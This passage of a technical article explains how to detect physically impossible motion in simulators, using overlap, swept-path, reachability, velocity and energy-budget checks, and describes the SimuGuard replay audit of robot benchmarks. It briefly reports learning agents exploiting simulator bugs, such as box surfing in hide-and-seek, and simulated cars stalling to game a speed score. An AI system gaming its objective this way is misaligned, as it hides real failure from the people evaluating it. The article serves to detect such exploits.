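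The contact list can be wrong, though. In one LIBERO episode, Zhou and colleagues found a reported overlap of 242.8 mm between a mug and a plate of a microwave, with a contact force of 412 N. MuJoCo's distance function gave an overlap of 1.4 mm. The mug left the gripper at 1.57 m/s, and the episode failed. Recomputing the depths with the distance function takes longer but exposes errors like this one. However, according to the documentation, the function's results are inaccurate with the engine's older collision code.

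A reported depth should also be consistent with the bodies' motion, because a real overlap can deepen only as fast as the bodies move. Zhou and colleagues applied this rule to 832 sudden motions in RoboLab, a robot benchmark from NVIDIA that runs on PhysX. In 60 of them, the reported depth was over 2 mm greater than the distance the two bodies had just moved. In one case, the reported overlap between a bottle of dressing and a robot finger reached 30 mm in a single step, while the bottle moved 0.1 mm.

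Even with correct depths, an engine with soft contacts like MuJoCo's needs a tolerance. Suppose the contact acts like a spring. An object at rest sinks to the depth $d_0$ at which the spring carries its weight. If the same object arrives at speed *u*, the spring stops it at a depth of roughly

$$d_{\max} \approx u\sqrt{\frac{d_0}{g}}.$$

An object that rests 0.5 mm deep in a surface sinks about 7 mm, or 14 times its resting depth, when it hits that surface at 1 m/s. A tolerance of 1 mm would flag an object that the robot drops from a height of 5 cm. A tolerance of 10 mm would accept the drop but miss an object stuck 8 mm deep in a shelf.

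In this model the object leaves the surface after about 22 ms, so a deep overlap that lasts much longer isn't an ordinary impact. Real engines add damping, which makes the impact shallower, so it is safer to measure the depths than to calculate them. This can be done by dropping each object, letting it settle and recording the depths. The measurements hold only for the solver settings used. By default, MuJoCo raises the time constant of every contact to at least two physics steps, so a longer step can make the contacts softer.

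An overlap can be present in the initial state, before the policy acts. LIBERO stores 2,000 initial states, 50 for each of its 40 tasks. Zhou and colleagues found that 650 of them place objects inside the floor or a table. These are all 500 states of the LIBERO-Object task group and all 150 states of three tasks in another group, LIBERO-10. The objects sit up to 37.7 mm deep in the floor and up to 14.6 mm deep in the table. The depth is the same in every stored state of a scene because those states differ only in horizontal positions, so the 650 errors seem to come from a few wrong heights.

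In one of these states, a bottle of salad dressing starts 37.7 mm below the floor's surface, a milk carton 34.8 mm and a can of alphabet soup 23.6 mm. During the first 10 ms, the contact forces throw all three upwards at 0.86 to 1.38 m/s, although the robot isn't touching them. They land less than 0.3 s into the episode and have stopped moving by the time the policy takes over at 0.75 s.

The overlaps had little visible effect on the score. The robot model π0.5, which turns camera images and an instruction into actions, succeeded in 96.2% of the 130 episodes that started from these states and in 94.8% of the other 270. The two groups contain different tasks, so this comparison can't rule out a small effect. The objects come to rest before the model acts, which is better evidence that the overlaps do little harm.

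These physically impossible states are not simulator exploits, since no optimiser produced them and they don't appear to raise the score. A check that starts at the first physics step would still flag almost a third of LIBERO's stored states, while one that starts with the policy's first action would miss the problem.

### The line between two positions

A fast body can skip a wall between two physics steps and leave no overlap to detect. The swept test therefore examines the straight line between two successive positions $p_0$ and $p_1$,

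$$p(s) = p_0 + s\,(p_1 - p_0), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1,$$

and flags the pair if any point on the line lies inside a wall.

For example, seen from above, a wall 2 cm thick extends from *x* = 1.00 to 1.02 m and from *y* = 0 to 2 m. In one 4 ms step, a point-like agent moves from (0.985, 0.500) to (1.025, 0.530). Both positions are in the arena and outside the wall, so they pass the containment and overlap tests. But the line between them reaches *x* = 1.00 a fraction *s* = 0.015/0.040 = 0.375 of the way along, where *y* = 0.500 + 0.375 × 0.030 ≈ 0.511. This is between 0 and 2 m, so the line crosses the wall.

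For a round agent, the check thickens the wall by the agent's radius on all sides and then tests whether the path of the agent's centre crosses it. A long body that rotates is harder to check because its ends can sweep through a wall while its centre barely moves. Testing several points on the body catches most such cases.

Simulators often include functions that can test whether a surface lies between two logged positions, $p_0$ and $p_1$. MuJoCo has ray-casting functions that find the first surface a ray $p + xv$ hits and return *x*, or −1 if the ray hits nothing. If the ray starts at $p_0$ and *v* is $p_1 - p_0$, a result between 0 and 1 means that a surface lies between the two positions. The test has to exclude the agent's own body, and it can give a wrong result if a door opened or closed between the two log entries.

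The straight line is only a guess at the real path, and the guess gets worse as the log gets sparser. Suppose an agent walks around the end of the same wall at 1 m/s, going from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.8, −0.2), then to (1.2, −0.2), and finally to (1.2, 0.2), which takes 1.2 s. If the log contains a position every 0.4 s, all three lines stay clear of the wall. If it contains a position only every 1.2 s, the line between the first and last points crosses the wall at *y* = 0.2, and the swept test flags a legal walk.

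Comparing the shortest detour with the time available identifies this false alarm. The shortest way around the end of the wall is 0.57 m, which an agent can cover in 1.2 s at 0.48 m/s. The agent that appeared on the other side after 4 ms would have needed a detour of 1.05 m, at about 260 m/s. A flag from the swept test is conclusive only if the agent could not have completed any legal detour in time.

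### Reachability

A reachability test applies this comparison to the whole map. A move from $p_0$ to $p_1$ between times $t_0$ and $t_1$ passes if

$$D(p_0, p_1) \le v_{\max}\,(t_1 - t_0),$$

where *D* is the length of the shortest legal path and $v_{\max}$ is the agent's top speed. If no legal path exists, *D* is infinite and the move fails however long it took.

Video games often come with a suitable map, called a navigation mesh, which divides the walkable ground into connected polygons. One can treat the polygons as a network and search it for the shortest path. In *Navigation and Exploration in 3D-Game Automated Play Testing*, Prasetya, Smits and colleagues (2020) discuss how to use such geometry and path-finding to steer automated testers. They argue that any automated test of a computer game needs a layer that handles navigation.

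A single search from the starting point gives the distance to every polygon, so each check is then a lookup. But this version of the test grows weaker as the episode goes on, because an agent that has been walking for minutes could legally be almost anywhere. The test would accept a position behind a wall even if the agent had gone through the wall to get there. Testing successive positions avoids this problem but requires many more searches. A reasonable compromise is to search only when the swept test flags a pair.

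The map also has to include every position the agent can reach within the rules. In hide-and-seek, seekers could use a ramp to climb into a closed fort, and a check that used only a mesh of the ground would wrongly flag that move as impossible.

Game testers also find holes in the map by sending out agents to explore and checking whether they reach places they shouldn't be able to reach. Lu, Georgescu and Verwey (2022), in *Go-Explore Complex 3D Game Environments for Automated Reachability Testing*, looked for bugs such as players falling through the floor or getting stuck in walls. They adapted Go-Explore, an algorithm that saves checkpoints across the map, selects promising ones and explores onwards from there. It can therefore explore a remote corner from a nearby checkpoint instead of from the start of the level. Simple rules of thumb based on the navigation mesh guide the search, which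 needs neither human demonstrations nor knowledge of the game's dynamics.

With several agents running in parallel, the method could cover a world of 1.5 km by 1.5 km within 10 hours on one machine. Lu and colleagues report that it covered far more of the mesh and discovered far more distinct positions than more complicated methods did, including reinforcement learning with a curiosity reward, which an agent receives for reaching unfamiliar states.

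Agents can visit every square metre of floor without finding every hole, because a wall may let a body through only at a certain speed or angle, as with the ramps in hide-and-seek.

*CCPT* (2022), short for "curiosity-conditioned proximal trajectories", presents a method for training agents to explore close to a demonstrated path. The agents learn partly by imitating demonstrated trajectories and partly from a curiosity reward. The reward function also helps to filter the recorded trajectories and highlight those that contain bugs, such as a missing collision box (the invisible shape that makes an object solid).

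This approach suits a designer who can demonstrate the intended route but has no complete map of legal routes. An unfamiliar trajectory can still be legal, for example if it includes a difficult jump that the designer never tried, so someone has to inspect the highlighted trajectories or run a swept test on them. Because curiosity rewards the agents for novelty, they may also find holes that would not help a policy earn an ordinary task reward.

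## Checking velocities, momentum and energy

Position checks can miss an object that moves impossibly fast. For example, a can might shoot out of a basket into open air faster than any robot could have thrown it, yet stay inside the arena, cross no wall and overlap nothing on its way. Detecting this kind of error requires velocities, and the stricter tests also need masses, friction coefficients, contacts and motor forces.

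### Positions against velocities

A log of positions and velocities is enough to check whether the two agree. A body that moves from $p_n$ to $p_{n+1}$ in a physics step of length *h* should satisfy

$$\lVert p_{n+1} - p_n - h\,v \rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

Explicit Euler uses the old velocity for *v*, while an integrator that updates the velocity first uses the new one. With the matching choice, the left side is zero apart from rounding. The wrong choice adds an error of *ah*² for a body with acceleration *a*, which is 0.16 mm at 10 m/s² and a 4 ms step. A tolerance ε of 1 mm therefore allows ordinary motion with either choice and still detects a teleport. A body at 0.5 m/s should move 2 mm in such a step, so a 10 cm move must have a cause other than its velocity.

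This test often fails for harmless reasons. Some engines separate overlapping bodies by shifting their positions without changing their velocities. Removing a 5 mm overlap in one 4 ms step moves the body as far as it would travel at 1.25 m/s. If the shift is no longer than the overlap in the contact list, it is probably an ordinary correction. Resets and benchmark code that writes positions directly also cause failures, and you can identify these cases from a log of outside writes.

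Mistakes in the log also cause false alarms. The position and velocity must describe the same point on the body. If a can spins at 20 rad/s and its reference point lies 5 cm from its centre of mass, the velocities of the two points can differ by 1 m/s. Orientations need their own formula because engines usually store an orientation as four numbers and an angular velocity as three.

Position and velocity also have to come from the same moment. *Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, 2026) reports a mismatch in Reacher, a Gymnasium task with a two-jointed arm. Its observation combines joint angles from the end of the physics step with a fingertip position from earlier in the same step. The discrepancy was about 6 × 10⁻⁹, too small to affect training, and recomputing the body positions after the step reduced it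 to rounding error. The same mistake could matter in another log, because a fingertip moving at 3 m/s travels 12 mm in a 4 ms step.

Agreement between position and velocity doesn't show that the velocity is possible. The can whose speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s passes this check as long as its positions change to match.

### Limits on speed and acceleration

A fixed speed limit either misses some impossible speeds or flags some possible ones. Without air resistance, a body that falls 5 m reaches 9.9 m/s. A limit of 10 m/s allows for that fall, but it also misses a small walking robot moving at 9 m/s on flat ground. A limit of 5 m/s catches the robot but flags every fall of more than 1.3 m.

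SimuGuard's results show how much allowing for gravity matters. The tool's test for sudden motion at a contact flagged 20 events in a task where a robot drops bottles into a bin. Zhou and colleagues report that all 20 were drops, which the tool discarded after comparing each speed with the free-fall speed. On 60 episodes from six other tasks, the same comparison raised the tool's agreement with human raters from 39 episodes to 58.

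Friction gives a limit for anything that moves by pushing against flat ground. With a friction coefficient μ, the horizontal force is at most μ times the upward force from the ground. Over a time Δ*t*, the upward force has to carry the body's weight and supply any change in its vertical velocity, $\Delta v_z$. The horizontal velocity can therefore change by at most

$$\lVert \Delta v_{\text{hor}} \rVert \le \mu\,(g\,\Delta t + \Delta v_z).$$

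With μ = 0.8 and no change in vertical velocity, a walker can gain at most 3.9 m/s in half a second, however strong its motors are. If it goes from rest to 6 m/s in that time, a force other than friction pushed it. The formula uses the velocity of the centre of mass, and it does not hold if the walker can push off a wall or hold on to something.

Collisions need a different limit, because they legitimately produce enormous accelerations. An object that hits a table at 1 m/s and stops within one 4 ms step decelerates at 250 m/s². But a collision can add only so much speed. If a body of mass *M* moving at speed *u* hits a resting object of mass *m* head-on, the object leaves at no more than

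$$\frac{2M}{M+m}\,u,$$

which is always less than 2*u*. A robot finger moving at 0.5 m/s can't knock a can away at 5 m/s in a single impact.

### Limits for simulated traffic

Researchers have used speed and acceleration limits most systematically on simulated cars. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), a survey, defines kinematic feasibility as a check that trajectories keep to bounds on velocity, acceleration and curvature that are consistent with how vehicles move. Curvature is the change in heading per metre travelled,

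$$\kappa = \frac{\Delta\psi}{d},$$

or one divided by the turning radius. A limit of 0.3 per metre corresponds to a radius of 3.3 m.

Published limits differ widely. *Physically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2021) derives separate limits for braking, speeding up and cornering from a standard mid-size SUV, and reports that no recorded trajectory in its datasets breaks them. *Waymax* (2023), which presents a driving simulator, takes its limits from the highest values in recorded driving, with some slack. *TrajGen* (2022) counts any acceleration beyond 4 m/s² as a failure. *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021) tests only curvature, because discrete positions don't allow accurate estimates of speed and acceleration.

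| Work | Acceleration limit | Curvature limit |
|---|---|---|
| *Physically Feasible Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* | −12 to 8 m/s² along the path, 10 m/s² sideways | 0.3 per metre |
| *Waymax* | 6 m/s² | 0.3 per metre |
| *TrajGen* | 4 m/s² | None stated |
| *Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* | None | 0.33 per metre |

A car that brakes at 8 m/s², as a real car can on a dry road, passes the SUV's limits and fails those of *Waymax* and *TrajGen*. Limits based on recorded driving are good at detecting unusual driving, but a motion that exceeds them may still be possible. A curvature limit alone is too loose at high speed. It would pass a car that follows a curve of *κ* = 0.3 per metre at 30 m/s, although its sideways acceleration, *v*²*κ*, would be 270 m/s².

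Curvature has the opposite problem at low speed. If a car moves forward 1 cm between two log entries and its recorded heading wobbles by 0.01 radians, the formula gives a curvature of 1 per metre, more than three times the usual limit. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for simulated traffic, therefore sets the curvature to zero whenever the current or the next speed is below 0.6 m/s. This prevents false alarms, but the check then misses a parked car spinning on the spot.

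Running a check on recorded driving gives an estimate of the check's false-alarm rate, since real cars drove those trajectories. *Boundary-Guided Trajectory Prediction for Road Aware and Physically Feasible Autonomous Driving* (2025) applies its limits to recorded traffic from the AV2 dataset and to the output of HPTR, a neural network that predicts where road users will go.

| | Steps over the acceleration limit | Steps over the curvature limit | Trajectories with any violation |
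|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic | 0.6% | 9.4% | 28.9% |
| HPTR's predictions | 3.7% | 11.9% | 89.1% |

The test flags more than a quarter of real trajectories. The acceleration limit is more informative than the curvature limit, because the predictions break it six times as often as the recordings do. The predictions break the curvature limit only 1.3 times as often, so a curvature flag alone is weak evidence against the predictor.

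The false alarms come largely from measurement errors, which grow when one computes accelerations from positions. If each position has an independent random error of 5 cm and the log has ten positions per second, the acceleration computed from three successive positions has an error of about 12 m/s², twice the limit in *Waymax*. *TPK* (2025) reports recorded accelerations of up to 202 m/s² for vehicles and 31 m/s² for pedestrians, and suggests that networks trained on such data learn to reproduce the sensor noise. These false-alarm rates therefore apply to agents that learned to drive from noisy recordings, but not to a physics simulator, which can log its exact velocities.

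### Free flight

A body that touches nothing is the easiest case to test, because gravity alone determines how its centre of mass moves. For an agent made of parts with masses $m_i$, the velocity of the centre of mass is the average $v_c = \sum m_i v_i / \sum m_i$. Between two physics steps without contact, it should change by

$$v_{c,n+1} - v_{c,n} = h\,g,$$

where *g* is the gravity vector. With a 4 ms step, the vertical velocity falls by 39 mm/s and the horizontal velocity stays the same. Motors inside the agent can't alter this, because their forces on its parts cancel.

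The agent's angular momentum about its centre of mass must stay constant too:

$$L = \sum_i \Big[ (p_i - p_c) \times m_i\,(v_i - v_c) + I_i\,\omega_i \Big],$$

where $I_i$ is the inertia of part *i* and $\omega_i$ its angular velocity. Checking the rate of spin instead would be a mistake. A diver who pulls in her limbs and halves her moment of inertia spins twice as fast with the same angular momentum, and a falling cat turns over with almost none.

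Suppose a 10 kg agent can apply a horizontal force of 50 N to its own body, even while it is in the air. Over a 0.4 s jump it gains 2 m/s of horizontal speed. Its height changes just as in a normal jump, so a test of vertical motion alone would pass it. The unexplained force is

$$F = m\left(\frac{v_{c,n+1} - v_{c,n}}{h} - g\right),$$

which gives 50 N forwards at every step. A force of this kind made box surfing possible in hide-and-seek, although a drone could produce it legitimately.

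"No contact" here means that the agent touches nothing outside itself. The test therefore still applies when an agent's own parts touch each other, and it could have shown how the collision error lifted Sims's jumping creatures.

Testing a falling body's velocity is safer than comparing its position with the exact parabola, because an integrator that updates velocity before position puts the body ½*gTh* below the parabola after a time *T*, where *h* is the time step. With a 4 ms step, the gap is almost 1 cm after half a second, even when the engine is working correctly. The log must also include every physics step, because it could otherwise miss a foot briefly touching the ground.

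Violations of this kind seem to be common in software that uses physics engines. *Runtime Failure Hunting for Physics Engine Based Software Systems* (2025) classifies 40% of the physics failures it studied as violations of gravity and 28.2% as violations of Newton's laws. The study covers bugs in applications, so it doesn't show how often learning agents exploit such bugs.

*PhysCodeBench* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for simulation programs written by language models, also includes momentum and free-fall tests. For falling objects, the researchers fitted an acceleration to the simulated motion and compared it with *g*. For collisions, they measured the relative change in total momentum. Both tests had a tolerance of 5%. In 102 test scenes, programs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by then an old model, passed only 35.3% of the momentum and energy checks, counting only programs that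 ran. A system that the researchers trained for the task passed 81.4%.

Dividing by the initial momentum makes the collision test unreliable in some scenes. Two balls of equal mass that collide head-on at the same speed have a total momentum of zero, so even a rounding error gives an infinite relative error. Dividing by the sum of the magnitudes of the balls' momenta would avoid this.

### The energy budget

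When an agent is in contact with the ground, the energy budget still applies. The mechanical energy of all its parts is

$$E = \sum_i \left( \tfrac12 m_i \lVert v_i \rVert^2 + \tfrac12\,\omega_i^{T} I_i\,\omega_i + m_i g z_i \right) + E_{\text{springs}},$$

where $z_i$ is the height of part *i*. Between times $t_1$ and $t_2$, this energy may rise by no more than the work of the actuators and of outside forces:

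$$E(t_2) - E(t_1) \le W_{\text{act}} + W_{\text{ext}} + \varepsilon.$$

To calculate the actuators' work over one physics step, multiply each joint's motor torque by the angle it turned, then sum over all joints. The energy budget is an inequality because friction and impacts remove energy. Xie and colleagues apply a similar rule to soft bodies and fluids, whose energy may only fall.

If the log contains no motor torques, the motors' maximum power still gives an upper bound. Consider a 5 kg robot that starts from a crouch, at rest, and pushes off for 0.1 s with motors that deliver at most 200 W. It gains at most 200 W × 0.1 s = 20 J. Its centre of mass can rise by at most

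$$\frac{20\ \text{J}}{5\ \text{kg} \times 9.81\ \text{m/s}^2} \approx 0.41\ \text{m},$$

counted from the crouch. A rise of 1.5 m takes about 74 J, so 54 J have no known source. At full power, the motors would need 0.37 s to supply the whole amount.

Before calling the jump impossible, one has to rule out stored energy. A leg spring with a stiffness of about 10,700 N/m holds the missing 54 J when compressed by 10 cm. A robot that arrives at a run of 4.6 m/s has the same amount of kinetic energy and could in principle convert it into height, as a pole vaulter does. Including the springs in *E* and starting the budget before the run-up accounts for both sources. If the robot was standing still and has no springs, the simulator supplied the energy.

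The same calculation works for objects. When RoboTwin's 10 g can accelerated from 0.2 to 22 m/s, it gained 2.4 J, as Zhou and colleagues point out, while no part of the robot was touching it. That energy would lift the can almost 25 m. The basket could have supplied it only by losing the same amount, and a 0.5 kg basket would have to be moving at about 3 m/s to have that much kinetic energy.

Soft contacts act partly like springs, so an object's energy falls during the first half of an impact and rises again during the second half. An energy budget that starts at the deepest point of the contact would flag a normal bounce, so $t_1$ should be before the impact and $t_2$ after it.

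### What the logging rate hides

Logging velocities once per action instead of once per physics step can hide an error. Suppose a fault throws a resting object at 10 m/s for a single 2 ms step, then something stops it. In LIBERO, an action lasts 25 such steps, or 50 ms, so the log could show zero velocity and zero kinetic energy both before and after the error. But the object would have moved 2 cm, so comparing positions with velocities can still reveal the error.

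Over a longer interval *T*, the natural prediction for the displacement is *T* times the average of the two logged velocities. A legal motion can deviate from it, for example by speeding up and slowing down between the entries. If the acceleration never exceeds *A*, the deviation is at most

$$\frac{A\,T^2}{4}.$$

The tolerance therefore has to grow with the square of the logging interval. For a limit *A* of 20 m/s² and a fault that lasts one 2 ms step, this gives the following values:

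| Logging interval | Largest legal deviation | Speed below which the fault can hide |
|---|---|---|
| 10 ms | 0.5 mm | 0.25 m/s |
| 20 ms | 2 mm | 1 m/s |
| 50 ms | 12.5 mm | 6.25 m/s |
| 100 ms | 50 mm | 25 m/s |

The 2 cm jump is detectable at 50 ms but not at 100 ms. This assumes the object touched nothing in between, since an impact can accelerate it beyond any reasonable limit.

Instead of keeping full logs, the simulator can compute a few quantities at every physics step and write a summary once per action: the highest speed, the largest disagreement between position and velocity, and the total work done by the motors. The total work is especially useful because torques logged once per action don't show how hard the motors pushed in between. These summaries add little computation and preserve the evidence of a fault even if the full states are lost.

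### Tolerances from clean runs

Every test so far needs a tolerance, because physics engines lose and gain a little energy even when nothing is wrong. A percentage of the total energy is a poor choice because potential energy depends on which height counts as zero. Moving the origin of the scene down by 10 m would change the tolerance without changing the physics.

It is better to set the tolerance just above the errors measured in runs known to be clean. If the tolerance equals the largest error in 999 clean episodes, the next clean episode has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding it, provided it resembles the others. A tolerance measured on a slow walk would therefore be too strict for a sprint. Someone also has to check the reference runs for exploits, because an exploit among them would raise the tolerance enough to go undetected. Runs with scripted motions are a good start, although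 RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations also contain contact artifacts.

Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael check quantities that should stay constant, such as energy, and geometric relations that should always hold. They compare the errors in the system under test with the normal variation in a reference system rather than with a fixed threshold, because measurement noise raises the error even in a healthy system. They injected 15 faults, including wrong masses, a missing Coriolis term and swapped observations, into simulations of Reacher and of Acrobot, a two-link pendulum. Without noise, their method found all 15 and raised no false alarms on two healthy systems. With a noise level of 10⁻³, it found 12 when they compared whole trajectories.

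Two healthy systems are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, so each setting also included 500 comparisons between copies that differed only in their random seeds. The intended rate was 1%, but the actual rate was clearly higher in three settings, all on Acrobot. In all three, the test had cut trajectories into blocks and treated the blocks as independent. Tests on whole trajectories showed no such excess. Neighbouring steps of an episode resemble each other, so a thousand steps from one clean episode provide much less evidence than one step from each of a thousand episodes.

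The engine's own errors limit what a check can detect, whatever its tolerance. At Acrobot's standard step of 0.2 s, the energy drifts enough to hide a 30% error in a mass or a length. With a step of 0.05 s, the test detected errors of 0.1%.

These are the best error rates available for conservation tests, but they come from smooth systems without contacts. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael exclude walking robots with many contacts, and their search for conserved quantities found none on the simulated walkers Hopper and HalfCheetah. The actuated energy budget could still be used on such walkers, but nobody seems to have published its false-alarm rate for them. The faults Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael tested were also errors in the equations or the observations, which affect every episode, whereas a contact exploit may last a few milliseconds.

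*PHYFU* (2023) argues against using another physics engine as a reference. Its preliminary study found that two engines can disagree without either being faulty, because they model the same process differently or solve the equations by different methods. The paper instead tests engines with automatically generated scenes and rules based on physical laws.

### Impossible motion that passes

The energy budget limits only gains, so an exploit that adds no energy passes the check. The ramp that went through the wall in hide-and-seek needed no extra energy. A robot could also learn to jump from great heights because the simulated ground absorbs any impact, and it would lose energy at every landing. Detecting these cases requires an overlap test or a limit on contact forces.

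A test applied to each step can miss small energy gains that add up. If it allows an error of 0.01 J per 2 ms step, an agent can gain 5 J in one second, a quarter of the energy in the jumper's whole push. Summing the errors over a longer window makes such gains easier to detect. If the engine's normal errors are independent and average to zero, their sum over 500 steps is typically about 22 times the size of a single error. A steady gain of that size per step adds up to 500 times the single error.

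Even a long window can miss a gain that friction or drag uses up at once, as may have happened with Sims's twitching swimmers. The inequality would hold even if the integrator supplied most of the power. To find the excess, one has to compute the energy *D* that friction and drag removed and check the full balance:

$$E(t_2) - E(t_1) = W_{\text{act}} + W_{\text{ext}} - D.$$

If a swimmer loses 50 J per second to the water while its muscles supply only 10 J, the other 40 J come from a numerical error. *D* should come from the drag formula and the logged speeds rather than from the forces the engine applied, which may contain the same error.

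A wrong friction coefficient doesn't violate any conservation law. At a coefficient of 0.5, an object that slides at 3 m/s should stop after 0.92 m. If someone enters 0.05 by mistake, the object slides 9.2 m, and its energy still falls throughout the slide. Only a comparison with the intended coefficient or with a real object reveals the error. A policy that depends on slippery ground would fail on a real floor even after passing every test in the simulator.

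These tests also cannot detect behaviour that is possible but useless. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a traffic model that lets users steer the driving style of simulated road users through scores for safety, speed and other qualities. When the researchers steered an early version towards a better speed score, which penalised high speeds, 76% of the agents stalled, and the score improved six times as much as it did in the final model. A stationary car breaks no limit on speed, acceleration or energy. The researchers recognised the problem by tracking how many agents had stalled and by finding that the agents' average speed had dropped to 61% of that of recorded traffic.

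## Tracing an impossible velocity to its cause

The tests above can show that a velocity is impossible, but not what caused it or whether it decided the outcome of the episode. Zhou and colleagues investigated both questions for the can that flew out of RoboTwin's basket. Their tool, SimuGuard, finds such events in the log, repeats the episode exactly, and then repeats it with one physics setting changed. Their audit of five robot benchmarks appears to be the most complete published case of this kind.

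### The thrown can

In this episode, LingBot-VA puts the can into the basket and lets go. The can's speed later jumps from 0.2 to 22 m/s within one 4 ms step, an acceleration of about 5,400 m/s², or 550 times gravity. For a can that weighs 0.1 N, this requires a force of 54 N. The can flies out of the basket, and the benchmark's script records a failure. At the moment of the jump, the physics engine wrongly computes a deep overlap between the can and the basket wall, and pushes the can out within a single step.

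Of LingBot-VA's 90 scored attempts at the task, 37 contain at least one such jump. The can's median speed one step before the first jump was 0.15 m/s. The largest one-step rise in speed had a median of 5.7 m/s across these episodes. It was only 0.53 m/s in the mildest episode and 21.6 m/s in the most violent one, so the can that reached 22 m/s is the most extreme case.

### Three stages of detection

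SimuGuard first looks for sudden motion at a contact. An object becomes a candidate if it was in contact with another body during the previous 40 ms, its speed is above 0.5 m/s, and its velocity changes by at least 0.35 m/s in one 4 ms step. Gravity changes a falling object's velocity by only 0.039 m/s in that time, so a smooth fall never qualifies. SimuGuard then follows the candidate for 240 ms. It confirms the event if the object covers at least 4 cm and either spends at least 16 ms in free flight or keeps colliding violently with its container.

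A falling bottle that strikes the rim of a bin can meet all of these conditions. The second stage therefore compares the object's peak speed in the 0.1 s after the event with the free-fall speed √(2*g*Δz), where Δz is the height it dropped before reaching that peak. SimuGuard keeps the event only if the ratio exceeds 1.5. After a drop of 30 cm, the free-fall speed is 2.4 m/s, so SimuGuard discards the event if the peak speed is 3.6 m/s or less. If the object has hardly dropped, SimuGuard sets the free-fall speed in the ratio to at least 0.05 m/s.

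The third stage discards events in which the robot moves the object through another body, as when its base shoves a basket with bread inside. SimuGuard lists every body that touched both the object and the robot in the 40 ms before the event. It discards the event if the object's peak speed is less than 1.5 times that of the fastest body on the list. It keeps the event with the thrown can because, even if a gripper had been holding the basket, the basket would have had to move at almost 15 m/s to explain the can's speed.

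| Recorded runs | Episodes | Events after stage 1 | After the gravity stage | After the carrier stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, 40 tasks | 800 | 12 | 10 | 10 |
| RoboTwin, eight tasks | 200 | 169 | 22 | 17 |
| RoboCasa, 50 tasks | 300 | 22 | 5 | 5 |
| RoboDojo, four tasks | 40 | 25 | 12 | 12 |

On RoboDojo, another benchmark that runs on PhysX, the gravity stage removed most of the false alarms. The carrier stage removed only five events, all in episodes that also contained other events, so it didn't change which episodes SimuGuard flagged.

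The factor of 1.5 can make SimuGuard miss impossible velocities or flag possible ones. Suppose an object falls half a metre and a false contact then throws it at 4 m/s. Free fall gives 3.1 m/s, so SimuGuard would discard the event as a fall. SimuGuard could also flag a light ball that a heavy basket moving at 0.6 m/s knocks away at almost 1.2 m/s, which is possible in an elastic collision. The stages compare speeds, whereas an energy budget would compute the work done on the object. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat human review as the final standard.

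### Exact replay

Testing whether the jump caused the failure requires the same episode without the jump. SimuGuard rebuilds the scene from its random seed and feeds the recorded motor commands to the simulator. It doesn't rerun the policy, because LingBot-VA samples its actions at random and may put the can somewhere else. If the replay works, each position and velocity matches the recording bit for bit.

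Every replay has to start from the first step, even though the can's jump comes around step 11,000, or 44 seconds into the episode. PhysX keeps internal information about contacts from one step to the next, and a state saved shortly before the jump wouldn't include it. NVIDIA's *Known Physics Limitations* acknowledges this and advises users to restart simulations from the beginning. When Zhou and colleagues restored a state while bodies were touching, RoboTwin's simulator drifted from the recording by millimetres to centimetres, and NVIDIA's Isaac Sim drifted by 0.2 to 1 mm after 500 steps. A difference of a millimetre can change whether a can touches the wall of a basket.

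Motor commands and a seed are still not enough to replay some benchmarks exactly. MuJoCo's solver starts each step from an initial guess based on the previous one, and the software under LIBERO overwrites this guess between steps. All 400 LIBERO episodes matched exactly when the recorded guesses were restored, but none of the 33 episodes tested without them matched. LIBERO also places some furniture with a random generator that the seed doesn't control, so SimuGuard has to write those positions back.

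Even a replay with correct physics can produce the wrong score. RoboTwin's success check uses how far the robot was told to open its gripper, which the physics engine doesn't store. In replays of 12 failures at stacking three bowls, SimuGuard reproduced all 12 outcomes when it restored this value and only seven when it didn't.

With these details in place, replays of 96 RoboTwin failures matched over 2.42 million physics steps. Three replays of a RoboTwin cabinet task diverged before the event of interest, and Zhou and colleagues excluded those episodes from their counts.

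Exact replay also depends on the software and the machine. According to *Reproducibility and Determinism*, in the documentation for Isaac Lab, a robot-learning framework built on Isaac Sim, rigid-body simulations give identical results on the same hardware and PhysX version. Rounding can change the results on other hardware. Gymnasium similarly warns that results can differ between MuJoCo versions. SimuGuard reproduced 25 RoboTwin episodes exactly on a second machine, but anyone archiving episodes for a later audit should record the engine version along with the seed.

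### Changing one setting

An exact replay makes a controlled experiment possible. SimuGuard replays the episode up to 0.1 s (25 physics steps) before the first artifact and then changes one parameter. It checks that everything before the change still matches the recording, so a different outcome must come from the change.

Zhou and colleagues also tried applying the changes from the first step of each episode. With a limit on the depenetration speed, 19 of the 21 failed can-task episodes with an artifact passed, but so did both failed episodes without one. The changed physics had altered the whole episode, including the grasp, so these replays couldn't isolate the artifact's effect.

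The researchers compared limiting the speed at which PhysX separates overlapping bodies to 1 m/s, raising the object's mass to 100 g, and letting the solver refine its contact forces more often within each step. NVIDIA's *Collision Behavior Guide* recommends all three for improving collisions and notes that a lower separation speed makes the response slower and can help avoid overshooting. At 1 m/s, PhysX needs five or six steps to undo an overlap of 21.5 mm, the median overlap it reported when it threw the can.

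| Change, from 0.1 s before the artifact | Can task: failures that pass | Can task: median peak speed | Stacking three bowls: failures that pass | Stacking three bowls: median peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depenetration at most 1 m/s | 18 of 21 | 1.39 m/s | 7 of 12 | 0.65 m/s |
| Object mass 100 g | 14 of 21 | 3.72 m/s | 5 of 12 | 2.12 m/s |
| More solver iterations | 12 of 21 | 11.20 m/s | 4 of 12 | 7.00 m/s |

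The peak speeds are better evidence than the successes. With more solver iterations, the can still shoots away at a median of 11 m/s, yet 12 of the failures turn into successes. Presumably some of those cans flew in a different direction and landed in the basket. Any change to the physics could produce successes by chance in this way.

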